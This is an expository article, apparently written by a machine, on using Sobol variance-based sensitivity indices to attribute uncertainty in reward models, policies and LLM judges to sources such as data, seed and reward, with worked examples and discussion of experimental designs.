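# Sobol sensitivity indices for attributing uncertainty in learned policies and reward models

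## What Sobol indices measure, and two kinds of input

Sobol indices divide the variance of a model's output among its uncertain inputs. If an input has an index of 0.7, it alone accounts for 70% of the output's variance. A companion index adds the variance that appears only when the input acts jointly with others. The method comes from the study of computer simulations. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies it to a formula with ten uncertain parameters that predicts the stress on a material under strain. One parameter alone explained about 70% of the variance in predicted stress, two others explained about 10% and 5%, and the joint action of two pairs of parameters explained a further 6% and 3%.

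Computing Sobol indices requires only a function and a probability distribution over its inputs, so the method also applies to neural networks. The inputs can be either what a trained model receives in use or the factors that shaped it during training. Confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions about a learned model.

### Reward models, policies and ensembles

A reward model is a network that scores outputs. In language model training, it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better text. The network learns to do this from preference data (*RewardBench 2*, 2025). Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call the reward model a proxy for human preferences. Developers use its scores to train a policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible next action in a given state. A chatbot is a policy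 whose state is the conversation so far and whose actions are the possible replies.

Two reward models trained in the same way on the same data will score the same response differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on one preference dataset, with the same settings and number of passes through the data, and found that their scores for a short answer about who created Superman varied widely. One cause is that reward models learn from far less data than language models do; another is the randomness of the training procedure. Where people or AI systems supply absolute scores instead of comparisons, real differences of opinion also contribute. All of this uncertainty carries over to the policy. In a small simulation with three possible responses, Banerjee and colleagues found that a policy optimised on one noisy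 set of reward estimates did worse than picking a response at random 39% of the time.

An ensemble is a set of models that developers train for the same task with different data, random seeds or rewards, so that the spread of their outputs estimates how uncertain any one of them is. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version for reward models that takes less compute, with several small scoring networks on top of one pretrained language model. The mean of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty estimate.

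That spread is supposed to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains however much anyone knows about the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses both in one system. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks that estimate the long-run value of an action, and aleatoric uncertainty by the disagreement among human annotators about the same case. A policy adds aleatoric uncertainty of its own because it samples its actions. For example, a chatbot can answer the same prompt in two ways even when its probabilities are known exactly.

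More data of the same kind does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Young (2026) gives an example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training cases come from region A, where the labels are coin flips, but the question concerns region B, where one hidden bit determines the label. A million more cases from region A would carry no information about that bit, while a single case from region B would reveal it. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while epistemic uncertainty stays the same, because some training regimes drive every member to the same answer. An ensemble's spread can therefore be a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

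Even a good estimate gives only the size of the disagreement, as a single number per output. It doesn't show whether the data, the seed or the reward produced that disagreement. Sobol indices split the number into parts attributed to these sources.

### The variance decomposition

Let Y = f(X₁, …, X_d), where the inputs are independent random variables and Y has finite variance. Many treatments take the inputs to be uniform between 0 and 1, but the result holds for independent inputs with any distributions, as Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, point out. Begin with the overall mean:

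f₀ = E[Y]

Next, for each input, take the average output at a given value of that input, with all the other inputs varying freely, and subtract the overall mean. Statisticians call this the main effect:

f_i(x_i) = E[Y | X_i = x_i] − f₀

For each pair of inputs, take the average output given both values and subtract everything that the previous steps have already counted:

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[Y | X_i = x_i, X_j = x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f₀

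Triples follow the same pattern, then larger sets, up to a last term with all d inputs that picks up whatever remains. By construction the terms add back up to f:

f = f₀ + Σ f_i + Σ f_ij + … + f_12…d

Independence is first needed to show that every term except f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. For a main effect, this follows directly from the definition. For f₁₂, holding x₁ fixed and averaging over X₂ gives E[Y | x₁] − f₁(x₁) − E[f₂(X₂) | x₁] − f₀. The third term is zero if X₂ has the same distribution for every value of x₁, which is what independence means. The other terms cancel by the definition of f₁.

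Now take any two different terms and multiply them. At least one input appears in one term and not in the other. Average the product over that input while holding everything else fixed: the term without the input stays constant, the term with it averages to zero, and so the product averages to zero. Subtract f₀ from both sides of the sum, square, and take expectations. All the cross products vanish, which leaves

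Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d

where each V is the variance of the corresponding term. This is the Hoeffding decomposition, also known as the functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. (When inputs depend on one another the cross products can survive, and then the shares no longer have this simple reading.)

The first-order index of input i is its main effect's share of the total:

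S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y) = V_i / Var(Y)

It is also the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of X_i and nothing else. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) compares such normalised indices to R² in regression, the proportion of variance explained. The total-order index reverses the experiment. Suppose that someone learns every input except X_i, and ask how much variance remains:

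T_i = E[Var(Y | all inputs but i)] / Var(Y)

When all the other inputs are fixed, every term that does not contain X_i is constant. Only the main effect of X_i and the interactions that include it still vary, so T_i is the sum of all the V terms that contain i, divided by Var(Y).

The V terms add up to the variance. The first-order indices leave out the interactions, so they sum to at most 1. Sobol′ (2001) notes in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* that this sum reaches 1 only when f is a sum of functions of one variable each. The total-order indices count each interaction once for every input in it, so they sum to at least 1. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, gives their exact sum, which is obtained by multiplying each V by the number of inputs in its term, adding the results, and dividing by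 the variance. This sum is the function's mean dimension, roughly how many inputs act together in a typical piece of the variance.

An input acts on its own when S_i and T_i are close, while a large gap between them means it interacts strongly with other inputs (*Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, 2021). Ranking inputs by S_i alone can therefore be badly misleading. Sobol′ gives the example of two chemical elements whose amounts each have a small first-order index, while the index of the pair is large because the output depends mainly on compounds containing both. A small T_i is much stronger evidence than a small S_i that an input is unimportant. Sobol′ proves that if an input is fixed at a value drawn at random from its range, then with probability at least one half the mean squared error of the simplified function, as a fraction of the variance, is less than three times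 T_i. For an input with T_i = 0.01, the error therefore has at least an even chance of being below 3% of the variance.

Ten inputs give 1,023 variance components but only ten first-order and ten total-order indices, so most work reports only those twenty indices and estimates them by running the model many times. These indices summarize uncertainty by variance alone, which Francom and Nachtsheim count as a possible disadvantage because other features of the output's distribution may matter too.

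The decomposition is much older than the indices. Owen traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, which split the variance of a quantity among factors on a finite grid. *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (Hoeffding, 1948) studied U-statistics, which average a function over every choice of a few observations from a sample, and Owen credits Hoeffding with extending the decomposition from grids to general functions. Ilya Sobol' arrived at it separately in a 1969 book on numerical integration. Sobol' introduced the sensitivity indices in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), a Russian paper usually cited in its 1993 English translation. In 2001, Sobol' described the indices themselves as "more or less evident" and saw the breakthrough in the algorithm, which estimates them from values of the function alone.

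Sources differ on who introduced the total-order index. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*, present the "total effect" of a parameter as their study's computational novelty, while Owen attributes both kinds of index to the 1993 translation.

### A function with an interaction

Take y = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The mean of y is 0, so averaging y over x₂ at a given x₁ gives the main effect of x₁, which is 2x₁. Averaging over x₁ at a given x₂ gives the main effect of x₂, which is x₂. The remaining term, x₁x₂, is the interaction. The variances of these three terms are 4, 1 and 1, for a total of 6.

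| | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4/6 = 0.667 | 5/6 = 0.833 |
| x₂ | 1/6 = 0.167 | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| Sum | 0.833 | 1.167 |

The interaction accounts for 1/6 of the output variance, or about 0.167. The first-order indices therefore sum to 5/6, while the total-order indices sum to 7/6 because the interaction is included in the total for each input.

The definition of T₁ gives the same number. With x₂ fixed, y = (2 + x₂)x₁ + x₂ has variance (2 + x₂)². This averages to 4 + 1 = 5 over x₂, and dividing by the total variance of 6 gives 0.833. The factor 2 + x₂ also shows how the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Raising x₁ by one unit raises y by 3 when x₂ is 1 but doesn't change y when x₂ is −2.

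These indices depend on both the function and the input distribution. Suppose the function stays the same but the mean of x₂ changes from 0 to 1, so that x₂ = 1 + z with z standard normal. Then y = 1 + 3x₁ + z + x₁z, the variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, and S₁ rises from 0.667 to 0.818. Part of what looked like an interaction now counts toward the main effect of x₁. The same thing happens, with larger consequences, when the inputs include a model's learned weights.

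### Features and sources of uncertainty

A feature is a property of what a trained model is given when used, such as the length of a response or one coordinate of a state. To study features, researchers hold one trained model fixed and vary what it receives. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) train a network, freeze it, and divide the variance of its predictions among input features such as a defendant's age and number of prior offences. Their causal measure is related to Sobol indices, and they prove that, for independent features, one version of it splits each interaction's Sobol index equally among the features involved.

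A source of uncertainty is something unknown or arbitrary that shaped the trained model, such as the data sample, the random seed or the reward function. Here the case given to the model stays fixed while the training varies. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents an unknown true reward as a probability distribution over reward functions, which is the form that a Sobol decomposition needs. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) apply such a decomposition to a policy in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*. They train GFlowNets on many plausible versions of an uncertain reward. GFlowNets are generative flow networks that build objects step by step and aim to produce each with probability proportional to its reward. The inputs in the decomposition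 are components of the variation in the reward, and the output is the policy's action probabilities.

A toy reward model shows how far apart the two kinds of answer can be. Suppose that a response's score is

r = a · correctness + b · length

where correctness and length are independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a length of 1 means one standard deviation longer than average. The weights a and b come out of training. Across retrained models a has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, and b has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the two vary independently of each other and of the response. In a real project the inputs would be the data sample and the seed, which move the weights; a and b stand in for them here.

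The average model has a = 2 and b = 0.5. Across responses, correctness contributes a variance of 2² = 4 and length contributes 0.5² = 0.25. Correctness accounts for 4/4.25, or 94%, of the variance, so this model's output depends far more on correctness than on length.

If we instead fix a single response with correctness 1 and length 1 and retrain the model repeatedly, the response's score is a + b, with mean 2.5. Across the retrained models, a contributes 0.01 to the variance of the score and b contributes 1, so b accounts for 1/1.01, or 99%, of the variance, which reverses the earlier ranking. The weight on correctness, a, varies little between models, but the weight on length, b, varies so much that, if it is normally distributed, about 31% of the models would penalise longer responses.

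Both figures are right, but they are easy to misread. The 94% does not show that length is harmless, because the next training run may produce a model that weights it quite differently. In a model with b = 2.5, two standard deviations above the mean, length would account for 61% of the variance over responses. The 99% describes how the models differ from one another, not how much they reward length. A reward model can differ from its retrained copies in how it weights something that barely affects its own scores. Scores should vary over responses, since a reward model that scored every response alike would be useless, but variation over retrained models is a defect that developers would like to remove.

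It is tempting to settle the matter by letting everything vary at once, in one decomposition with four inputs. Write each weight as its mean plus a deviation:

r = 2 · correctness + 0.5 · length + (a − 2) · correctness + (b − 0.5) · length

These four terms are already the Hoeffding decomposition. Their variances are 4, 0.25, 0.01 and 1, which add up to 5.26. The features have main effects, but the weights act only through interactions, a with correctness and b with length. Correctness and length both average to zero over all responses, so r also averages to zero at any given value of a.

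| Input | Average model, over responses | Response (1, 1), over retrained models | All four vary: first-order | All four vary: total-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | fixed | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Length | 0.06 | fixed | 0.048 | 0.238 |
| Weight a | fixed | 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Weight b | fixed | 0.99 | 0 | 0.190 |

(In the columns for the average model and for the single response the function is additive, so the first-order and total-order indices coincide.)

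In this joint decomposition, a and b together account for 1.01/5.26, or 19%, of the variance, all of it through interactions. An analyst who read only the first-order indices would therefore conclude that retraining has no effect on the scores. The total-order indices rank the sources correctly, with b far above a. Length has a total-order index of 0.238 when everything varies, compared with a share of 0.06 in the average model, because averaging cancels the large positive and negative deviations of b in individual models.

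The zeros depend on where the features are centred, as S₁ did in the earlier example. If correctness had mean 1 instead of 0, changing a would shift the average score over all responses, so a would have a main effect. Its first-order index would then depend on the scale chosen for correctness as well as on the training.

Fixing the response avoids this, but the answer then holds only for that response. For any given response, the variance over retrained models is 0.01 · correctness² + length². If the response has exactly average length, the second term is zero, and the small disagreement that remains comes entirely from a.

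## Choosing the output and training an ensemble whose variation can be attributed

A decomposition over retrained models requires one number from each model. Most reward models learn from comparisons, which don't determine the absolute level of the scores. This complicates the obvious choice of output, a reward model's score for a response.

*RewardUQ* gives the usual training objective. For a prompt x with responses y and y′, the Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer y to

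σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and training adjusts r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models can therefore agree about every preference and still give scores ten points apart.

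Suppose each member of an ensemble scores two responses to one prompt at c + 1 and c, where c has variance 4 across members. Each score has variance 4, but the difference between the two scores is 1 in every member, so its variance is 0. A Sobol decomposition of the raw score would divide the variance of c among data, seed and other sources, even though retraining never changes which response scores higher.

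*RewardUQ* describes centring the scores as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. It centres them by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. Without the penalty, the uncertainty intervals of two responses can overlap even when every ensemble member ranks the pair the same way.

Subtraction removes the constant completely. The output can be the score of a response minus the score of a fixed comparison response to the same prompt, or minus the mean score of a fixed set of responses. The choice of comparison matters, because its score also varies between models. If the practical question is which of two answers the reward model will favour, the difference between those two answers is the natural output. Passing the difference through σ turns it into a preference probability, but this compresses large gaps: a rise from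 0 to 2 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and a rise from 4 to 6 moves it only from 0.982 to 0.998. (A model trained on absolute ratings does have a meaningful level, so its raw score can serve as the output.)

### Action probabilities and log-ratios

For a policy, the output is the probability of an action in a chosen state. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and a polynomial fitted to them directly can break both rules. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues avoid this by picking a reference action K and analysing g_k = log(p_k/p_K) for every other action k. A log-ratio can take any real value, and the softmax function always turns a set of them back into valid probabilities:

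p_k = exp(g_k) / (1 + Σ exp(g_j)), p_K = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(g_j))

where the sums run over all actions except K.

The logarithm magnifies differences between small probabilities. For small variations, the variance of log p is roughly the variance of p divided by p². Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to its logarithm, while raising one from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.18. An action that no ensemble member would take in practice can therefore have the largest variance in an analysis.

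In one task from Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues, a GFlowNet builds a causal graph of a protein network edge by edge, and the total policy variance at each step is at least about 100,000 on the log-ratio scale. Even if that total is a sum over all 110 log-ratios, the typical standard deviation is about 30, which corresponds to a factor of about 10¹³ in the ratio of two probabilities. They conclude that there is too little data to resolve the network. That may be right, but variance this large could also come from edges whose probability is negligible in every ensemble member. Computing the variance of the probabilities themselves would distinguish the two cases.

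The choice of reference action also affects the shares. Suppose a policy has three actions A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^u, 1 and e^v, where u and v are independent and have variances 1 and 4.

| Output for action A | Formula | Share of u | Share of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio with B as reference | u | 100% | 0% |
| Log-ratio with C as reference | u − v | 20% | 80% |
| Log-probability minus the mean of all three | (2u − v)/3 | 50% | 50% |

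All three rows describe the same policies. With C as the reference, most of the variance attributed to action A comes from C. A good reference is a real alternative to the action under study and has a substantial probability under every member's policy. Repeating the analysis on the probability scale, where p_A = e^u/(e^u + 1 + e^v), is also useful. On that scale u and v interact, although every row of the table is additive, so whether an interaction appears can depend on the choice of scale.

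### Turning a reward function into a few numbers

The inputs need numbers too. A reward function assigns a value to every possible object or response, while a Sobol decomposition needs a short list of random variables. Sometimes the list is obvious. If the reward is a weighted sum of named terms with uncertain weights, the weights are the inputs. In a task that adds random noise to a known curve, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use the two leading terms of the noise's known mathematical expansion. Where no such description exists, they use principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the main patterns in which the members' rewards vary together:

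1. Choose M objects or responses and have each of the L ensemble members score all of them. This gives each member a reward vector of M numbers.
2. Average the L vectors and subtract the average from each one.
3. Compute the M × M covariance matrix of the scores across members, and find its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. Each eigenvector is a pattern of joint change in the M scores, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that pattern across members.
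4. Multiply each member's centred vector by v_k, entry by entry, add up the products and divide by √λ_k. The result, z_k, is the member's position along pattern k, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the ensemble.
5. Keep the first d components. They explain (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) of the variance in the rewards.

An ensemble of L members has at most L − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so 50 members give at most 49 patterns. If some members are held out for testing, the analyst should find the patterns from the training members alone and then compute the test members' positions along them, as Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues do.

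For example, two responses to the same prompt might have scores that each have variance 5 across ensemble members, with covariance 4. PCA gives a first component that raises both scores equally, with eigenvalue 9, and a second that raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, with eigenvalue 1. Keeping only the first component retains 90% of the variance. But if the reward model was trained on preferences, that component is only the arbitrary constant, and the discarded 10% contains all the variation that affects which response scores higher. Subtracting each member's mean score for the prompt before the PCA removes the first component and leaves the second.

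PCA can discard patterns that matter to the policy, because it ranks them by how much they change the rewards. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues keep five components with 30.1% of the variance in a task on choosing the conditions for a chemical reaction, and two with 24.4% in a task where a small network writes arithmetic expressions. The discarded components get no index, and the remaining indices don't show how much was left out, because their denominator is the variance of the fitted function. For example, if the true output is 2z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃ and the analyst drops z₃, the true shares are 44%, 11% and 44%, but the fitted function gives 80% to z₁ and 20% to z₂.

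Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues argue that the patterns discarded in the reaction task are noise about individual reactions and have no coherent effect on the policy. As evidence, they cite the good coverage of their surrogate's uncertainty intervals. A more direct check is to measure how much of the output variance among new ensemble members the retained components predict. In the example they predict 5/9 of it, so the analyst should multiply both shares by 5/9 and report the remaining 4/9, or about 44%, as unattributed.

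Another problem is that PCA makes the components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Let Z be standard normal and W = (Z² − 1)/√2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is zero because the odd moments of Z vanish, yet Z completely determines W. If the policy's output equals W, then Z and W each have a first-order index of 1, so the indices sum to 2. First-order indices are guaranteed to sum to at most 1 only when the inputs are independent.

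Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues take correlations below 0.05 as evidence that their components are independent. This test is weak because PCA forces the correlations between components to zero across the members used to fit it. Zero correlation would imply independence if the components were jointly normal, but in their comparison of PCA with other embeddings, statistical tests rejected normality for the PCA components. Plotting the components against each other, or correlating their squares as well as their values, can reveal the kind of dependence in the example.

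It is also safer to report components with similar eigenvalues as a group. If λ₁ = λ₂, any rotation of the two patterns is equally valid. For an output proportional to z₁, the first component's share is 100%, but after a 45-degree rotation each component's share is 50%, while their combined share doesn't change.

### Which sources to vary

A principal component describes a pattern of disagreement between reward functions, but that pattern can mix the effects of data, seed and annotators. To tell these causes apart, the developer has to vary them separately when training the ensemble.

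The usual way to vary the data is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, instead give each training example a random positive weight, because the ordinary bootstrap omits some examples and they expect a neural network to fit the data better when it sees all of them. When many comparisons in a preference dataset share a prompt or an annotator, resampling individual comparisons understates how much a new round of data collection would change the model. It is better to resample prompts or annotators, keeping each one's comparisons together.

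A random seed usually controls several things at once. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains three language models in five ways, repeating each with three seeds. The seed changes the order of the data, the starting values of the small trainable matrices added to each network and, for reinforcement learning, the responses sampled during training. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 on a score for agreement with one political party. Reinforcement learning may be especially sensitive to the seed, since different sampled responses receive different rewards. When one seed controls all of these, the decomposition treats it as a single source of variation, and separating their effects would require a separate seed for each.

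Varying the fine-tuning seed doesn't capture the randomness of pretraining either. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models agreed substantially less when they started from networks pretrained with different seeds than when they started from the same pretrained network. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore underestimates the variance, and errors that all its members share don't appear in the variance.

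Annotators become a source of variation when each ensemble member learns from the labels of a different person or group. The decomposition then requires a distribution over the people who might have done the labelling, which drawing annotators at random from a large pool provides. Architecture is harder to handle because nobody draws architectures at random, so its share of the variance depends on the list of candidates. With two nearly identical networks the share will be close to zero, and adding one unusual network can make it large. An index for architecture therefore has little meaning without the list and the probability assigned to each candidate.

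The seed also matters in studies of other factors. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests whether biases in language models come mainly from pretraining or from instruction data, and fine-tunes on each instruction dataset with three seeds before comparing the two. Bias scores varied moderately between seeds. Averages over the seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned models, so they were a better basis for the comparison than single runs.

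### Crossed and nested designs

With two sources, data and seed, the output splits into a main effect of the data, a main effect of the seed and their interaction, with variances V_D, V_S and V_DS. An experiment can run the same seeds on every data sample (a crossed design) or new seeds for each data sample (a nested design), and what it can estimate depends on this choice.

| Design for 40 training runs | What the runs can estimate |
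|---|---|
| One data sample, 40 seeds | Seed variance for that sample only |
| 40 data samples, one new seed each | V_D + V_S + V_DS, with no way to split it |
| 10 data samples, 4 new seeds each (nested) | V_D, and the sum V_S + V_DS |
| 10 data samples, the same 4 seeds on each (crossed) | V_D, V_S and V_DS separately |

In the nested design, runs on the same data sample differ through both the seed's main effect and its interaction with the data. The variance within each data sample, averaged over samples, is V_S + V_DS, and dividing it by the total variance gives the total-order index of the seed. The design also gives the first-order index of the data, and these two indices are enough for many purposes.

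The crossed design also estimates the other two indices with the same amount of compute, but the example has only four seeds, so its estimate of V_S will be poor. If running the same code twice with the same data and seed gives different results, that noise is counted as part of the interaction unless the developer repeats some of the runs.

If the nested design has V_D = 0.30 and a seed variance of 0.20 within each data sample, the total variance is 0.50 and the first-order index of the data is 60%.

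The natural first step is to average the four runs on each data sample. Averaging shrinks the seed variation but leaves some of it, so the ten averages have an expected variance of 0.30 + 0.20/4 = 0.35. Analysis of variance corrects for this with two quantities. The between-sample mean square is the variance of the ten averages multiplied by the number of seeds, with expected value 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. The within-sample mean square is the average variance among runs on the same data, with expected value 0.2. The estimate of the data variance is then

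(1.4 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.30

and the data share is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. An analyst who used the raw variance of the averages would get 0.35/0.50, or 70%, because a quarter of the seed variance would count as an effect of the data.

With one seed per data sample, the runs have an expected variance of 0.50 and there is no within-sample variance to subtract. The results would look the same if the data variance were 0.50 with no seed effect, or the seed variance were 0.50 with no data effect. The reward ensemble in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) has this design, since each member gets its own random final layer and its own data sample, in which every comparison has weight 0 or 2 with equal probability. Changing both makes the members more diverse, but we can't tell from their disagreement which change produced it.

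A correct design can still give imprecise estimates. If the two observed mean squares in the example were 1.4 and 0.2, and the effects were normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the data share would run from about 30% to 86%. An unlimited number of seeds per data sample would narrow it only to about 42% to 83%, because there are still only ten data samples. The subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate when the true effect is small. Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero, which makes small effects look slightly larger on average than they are.

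The correction can change how a real experiment is interpreted. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains policies with two reward objectives, accuracy and faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each, and measures how much the policy's behaviour depends on its written reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages, 0.029 and 0.084, look clearly different, and their raw variance is 34% of the total variance. But the formula above gives mean squares of 0.00465 between objectives and 0.00445 between seeds, which attributes less than 2% of the variance to the objective. Six runs are too few to prove that the objective has no effect, but a developer who had trained only one policy per objective could have found that the accuracy objective produced the stronger dependence.

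The within-sample variance can also contain noise from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studies labels that sort training problems by difficulty, using sampled answers to each problem. With 32 answers per problem, the labels from models trained with different seeds had a similarity of 0.751, where 1 means identical sets. Two evaluations of the same model had a similarity of only 0.798, so sampling noise alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds. With 128 answers the figure was still about 74%, although that result rests on one pair of seeds. Evaluating each trained model at least twice reveals this noise. It is absent when the output is an action probability that the network gives directly.

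Jain and Bates ran a large nested experiment on four classification tasks. For each task, they made 25 reweighted versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each version (10 versions and 10 seeds for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images). They measured uncertainty by mutual information, which behaves like a scaled variance when variations are small. The ratio of uncertainty due to data to uncertainty due to seeds was 0.11 on the CIFAR-10 images, 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 on news articles and 0.66 on a set of 900 skin images, the smallest of the four datasets.

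These ratios may be somewhat too high. Jain and Bates average over a finite number of seeds, so by the argument above, the data part should still contain some seed variation, roughly 1/25 of the seed part in three tasks and 1/10 on ImageNet. That would account for about a third of the ratios for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and strengthens their conclusion that seeds dominated. But they studied classifiers, and the result may not hold for reward models trained on a small set of noisy preferences.

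### How much reward models and judges vary

Banerjee and colleagues built their ten reward models on Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model from Google. They first trained one complete reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. They then added nine more scoring heads, each a single linear layer with 2,048 weights. Finally, they froze the language model and trained the ten heads for half a pass through the data.

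On four test sets from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the variance across heads of the score for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3.81 in every set. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 2 between responses corresponds to a preference probability of 88%. Some of the variation could have come from the arbitrary constant described earlier, which cancels when the rejected response's score is subtracted from the preferred one's. The variance of that difference was also substantial, so constant shifts don't explain all of the variation.

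All ten heads used the same data and the same frozen network. They apparently also saw the examples in the same order, since one pass through the network produces all ten scores, so they differed mainly in their random starting values. A decomposition of this ensemble would attribute 100% of the variance to the seed by construction. The disagreement among the heads might also greatly understate the disagreement between reward models trained on different data or from different pretrained networks.

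The size of the spread also depends on how a developer produces it. *RewardUQ* compares four methods: 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen language model, 8 sets of trainable low-rank matrices that adjust all of its layers, 20 random dropout masks that switch off part of one network's final representation, and a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights. The base models came from the Qwen 3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from a series of Qwen 3 models already tuned as reward models. The two methods that need the most compute ran only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets held about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons.

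No method scored best in every setting on a metric that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored best in most settings but below the 20 heads on the smallest training set. The base model's size and prior training mattered more than the method. Methods that froze the base model gained a lot when it was already a reward model, while methods that trained the whole network depended less on the starting point.

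In this comparison, the training loss for the heads and the low-rank matrices includes a penalty that keeps each member close to its random starting point, to preserve diversity. The developer tunes the strength of this penalty, so an ensemble's "seed variance" depends partly on tuning, and its share can rise or fall even when the data and the reward-modelling task stay the same. The uncertainty intervals also affect attribution because they multiply the estimated spread by 2 for the ensembles and dropout but by 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

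Preference labels increasingly come from language models acting as judges, and two studies measure how much the choice of judge matters. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design in which five language models answered questions and all five judged every answer. It covered two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 general questions, and each model answered each one ten times. MindEval has 50 simulated mental health conversations, each repeated five times.

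| Variance of a single score | MT-Bench (scale 1–10) | MindEval (scale 1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Question or scenario | 0.39–1.53 | 0.005–0.034 |
| Repeated answer | 0–0.27 | 0.002–0.100 |
| Judge | 0.34–0.95 | 0.13–0.52 |
| Residual, including interactions | 0.56–1.49 | 0.06–0.21 |

(The ranges cover the five models under evaluation.)

By these figures, the judge's main effect accounts for 18% to 29% of the variance of a single MT-Bench score, depending on the model that wrote the answer, and for 32% to 73% on MindEval. With the same judges and scores, the judge's share rises above 94% if the output is instead a model's average over the whole benchmark, scored by one judge. This is because averaging over 80 questions divides the other variances by 80 but leaves the judge's offset unchanged.

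In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, using identical instructions. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the calls that all the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% from disagreements specific to particular calls. The share due to the calls was 74% for sentiment but 13% for integrity. It was lowest, at 4%, for a measure that required counting specific words under an explicit rule, so vague definitions can't fully explain the disagreement.

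The scoring model has a first-order index of about 33% and a total-order index of up to 66%. The total-order index is an upper limit because each model scored each call only once, so the interaction between model and call can't be separated from random noise. If a researcher only needs to rank the calls with a single model, that model's constant offset cancels, as the constant in a reward model does. The calls then account for 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2), or about 52%, of the remaining variance, which is consistent with the average rank correlation of 0.52 that Boustanifar and Mansouri found between models.

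## Estimating indices by running the model many times

A fully crossed design needs a run for every combination of levels, so five inputs with four levels each would take 1,024 runs. Pick-freeze sampling instead compares pairs of runs that share some inputs and differ in the others, and the number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

### The pick-freeze procedure

1. Draw N random settings of all d inputs and write them as the rows of a matrix A.
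2. Draw N more settings independently and write them as the rows of a matrix B.
3. For each input i, copy A and replace its i-th column with the i-th column of B. Call this hybrid matrix AB_i.
4. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d hybrids, which takes N(d + 2) runs.
5. Estimate Var(Y) from the outputs for A and B together, and compute, summing over the rows v,

S_i ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)_v · [f(AB_i)_v − f(A)_v] / Var(Y)

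T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A)_v − f(AB_i)_v]² / Var(Y)

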